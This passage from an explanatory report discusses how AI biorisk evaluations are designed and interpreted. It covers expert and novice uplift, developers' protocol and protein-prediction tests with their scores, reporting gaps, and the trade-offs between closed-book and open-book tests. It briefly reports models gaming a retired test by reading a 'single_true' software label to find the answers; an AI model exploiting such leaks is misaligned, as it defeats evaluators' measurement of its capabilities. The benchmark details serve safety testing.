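The answer also depends on who the user is. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers. A trained biologist who is new to a subject may already have the practical skills and mainly need help with unfamiliar papers, so a trial with novices provides little evidence about them.

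Automation could reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI systems turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared the supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The study did not show that novices could use the laboratory for dangerous work.

A malicious user would face further obstacles that neither reasoning nor practical skill would remove. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. The user would also have to obtain materials, for example, which the trial left out. Guerra adds that the risk of the whole process is very hard to test.

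### Supplied material in developers' tests

Recent system cards include several tests that give a model documents or data. OpenAI uses two sets of questions in which the model reads a laboratory procedure containing a mistake, along with a description of the failed result, and has to work out how to fix the procedure. One set uses published procedures, while the other uses procedures that scientists had used themselves and wrote out for the test because they were not available online. The expert score in the table is the 80th percentile, so about a fifth of the experts scored higher.

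| Procedures | Experts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unpublished | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra beat the expert score only on the unpublished procedures, so memory of the procedures themselves can't explain its best result. The two sets contain different questions, and OpenAI tested different groups of experts on them, so the table doesn't show whether publication made a difference. Both sets also test background knowledge, not just reasoning over the supplied material, because the model needs it to recognise the fault in the procedure it is given.

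Other tests use unpublished measurements. In one, OpenAI gave Astra results for about half of 411 altered versions of a human protein and asked it to predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction, which is below the provisional warning level of 0.60. Astra can't have memorised the answers, although the protein itself is well studied. In a version of the virus-shell task, Astra had thousands of labelled examples, a programming environment and web search. It scored 0.53, also below a warning level of 0.60. Because Astra had all three at once, the score doesn't show how much the search helped.

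Anthropic has a test that comes closer to an invented domain. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Claude Opus 5 did better on average than three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test, whom Anthropic describes as coming from the leading edge of the field.

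Anthropic also ran this test with eight earlier reports in the prompt, each with its score, to see whether models could learn from previous attempts. This resembles giving a model a small body of literature. But Anthropic raised the time limit from 2 hours to 24 and doubled the token limit too, so any improvement could come from the extra time and tokens. A proper ablation would keep those limits the same and remove only the reports.

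Clues can spoil these tests too. OpenAI retired one in which a model had to pick out which of five proteins would attach to a target. The model was not supposed to know that each group had only one right answer, but some versions worked it out from a software label that included "single_true".

Outsiders often can't check for such problems because developers leave out details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test with published procedures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test in the comparison.

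### What each kind of test can contribute

A closed-book hazard test, an invented-domain test and an open-book test on real hazardous material measure different things, so a risk assessment can use all three.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions on a hazardous subject | What the model could tell someone who has no literature, and whether filtering has worked | What the model could do with papers in the prompt |
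| Open-book questions in an invented domain | Whether the model can reason from facts it has not learned | Help from stored knowledge, and the work of finding and judging real papers |
| Open-book questions on real hazardous papers | How well the model uses the kind of material a malicious user might supply | How much comes from the papers, unless testers also remove them |

Closed-book tests are quick to run but easy to misread. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's four-option biology questions, so they left out questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. Refusals can instead make a model seem to know less than it does.

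An invented-domain test is the easiest to share, because the material is harmless and other researchers can check the questions. The open-book test on real papers is closer to actual misuse, but the researchers who build it may have to keep the material secret, and they need experts to write and grade the questions. They could reduce the danger by using papers from a neighbouring harmless field, though this would make the test somewhat less realistic.

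Testers can learn more from the combination of scores than from any one score. If a filtered model scores no better than chance on closed-book hazard questions but does well in an invented domain, filtering has probably made it less useful to someone without literature. It may still help a user who supplies papers. If it then does badly on real papers, testers can check whether it refused to answer, could not reconcile the papers or lacked background knowledge. The reason matters because a user might be able to supply missing background but not the ability to judge conflicting evidence.

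All three tests measure the model's answers, not whether a person could act on them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that assessing physical obstacles probably requires studies of people doing practical work. Researchers could also use such a study to test open-book reasoning by giving two groups the same folder of papers on a harmless procedure and letting only one group use a model. They could give a third group the model without the folder to separate the model's help with the papers from its help with everything else.
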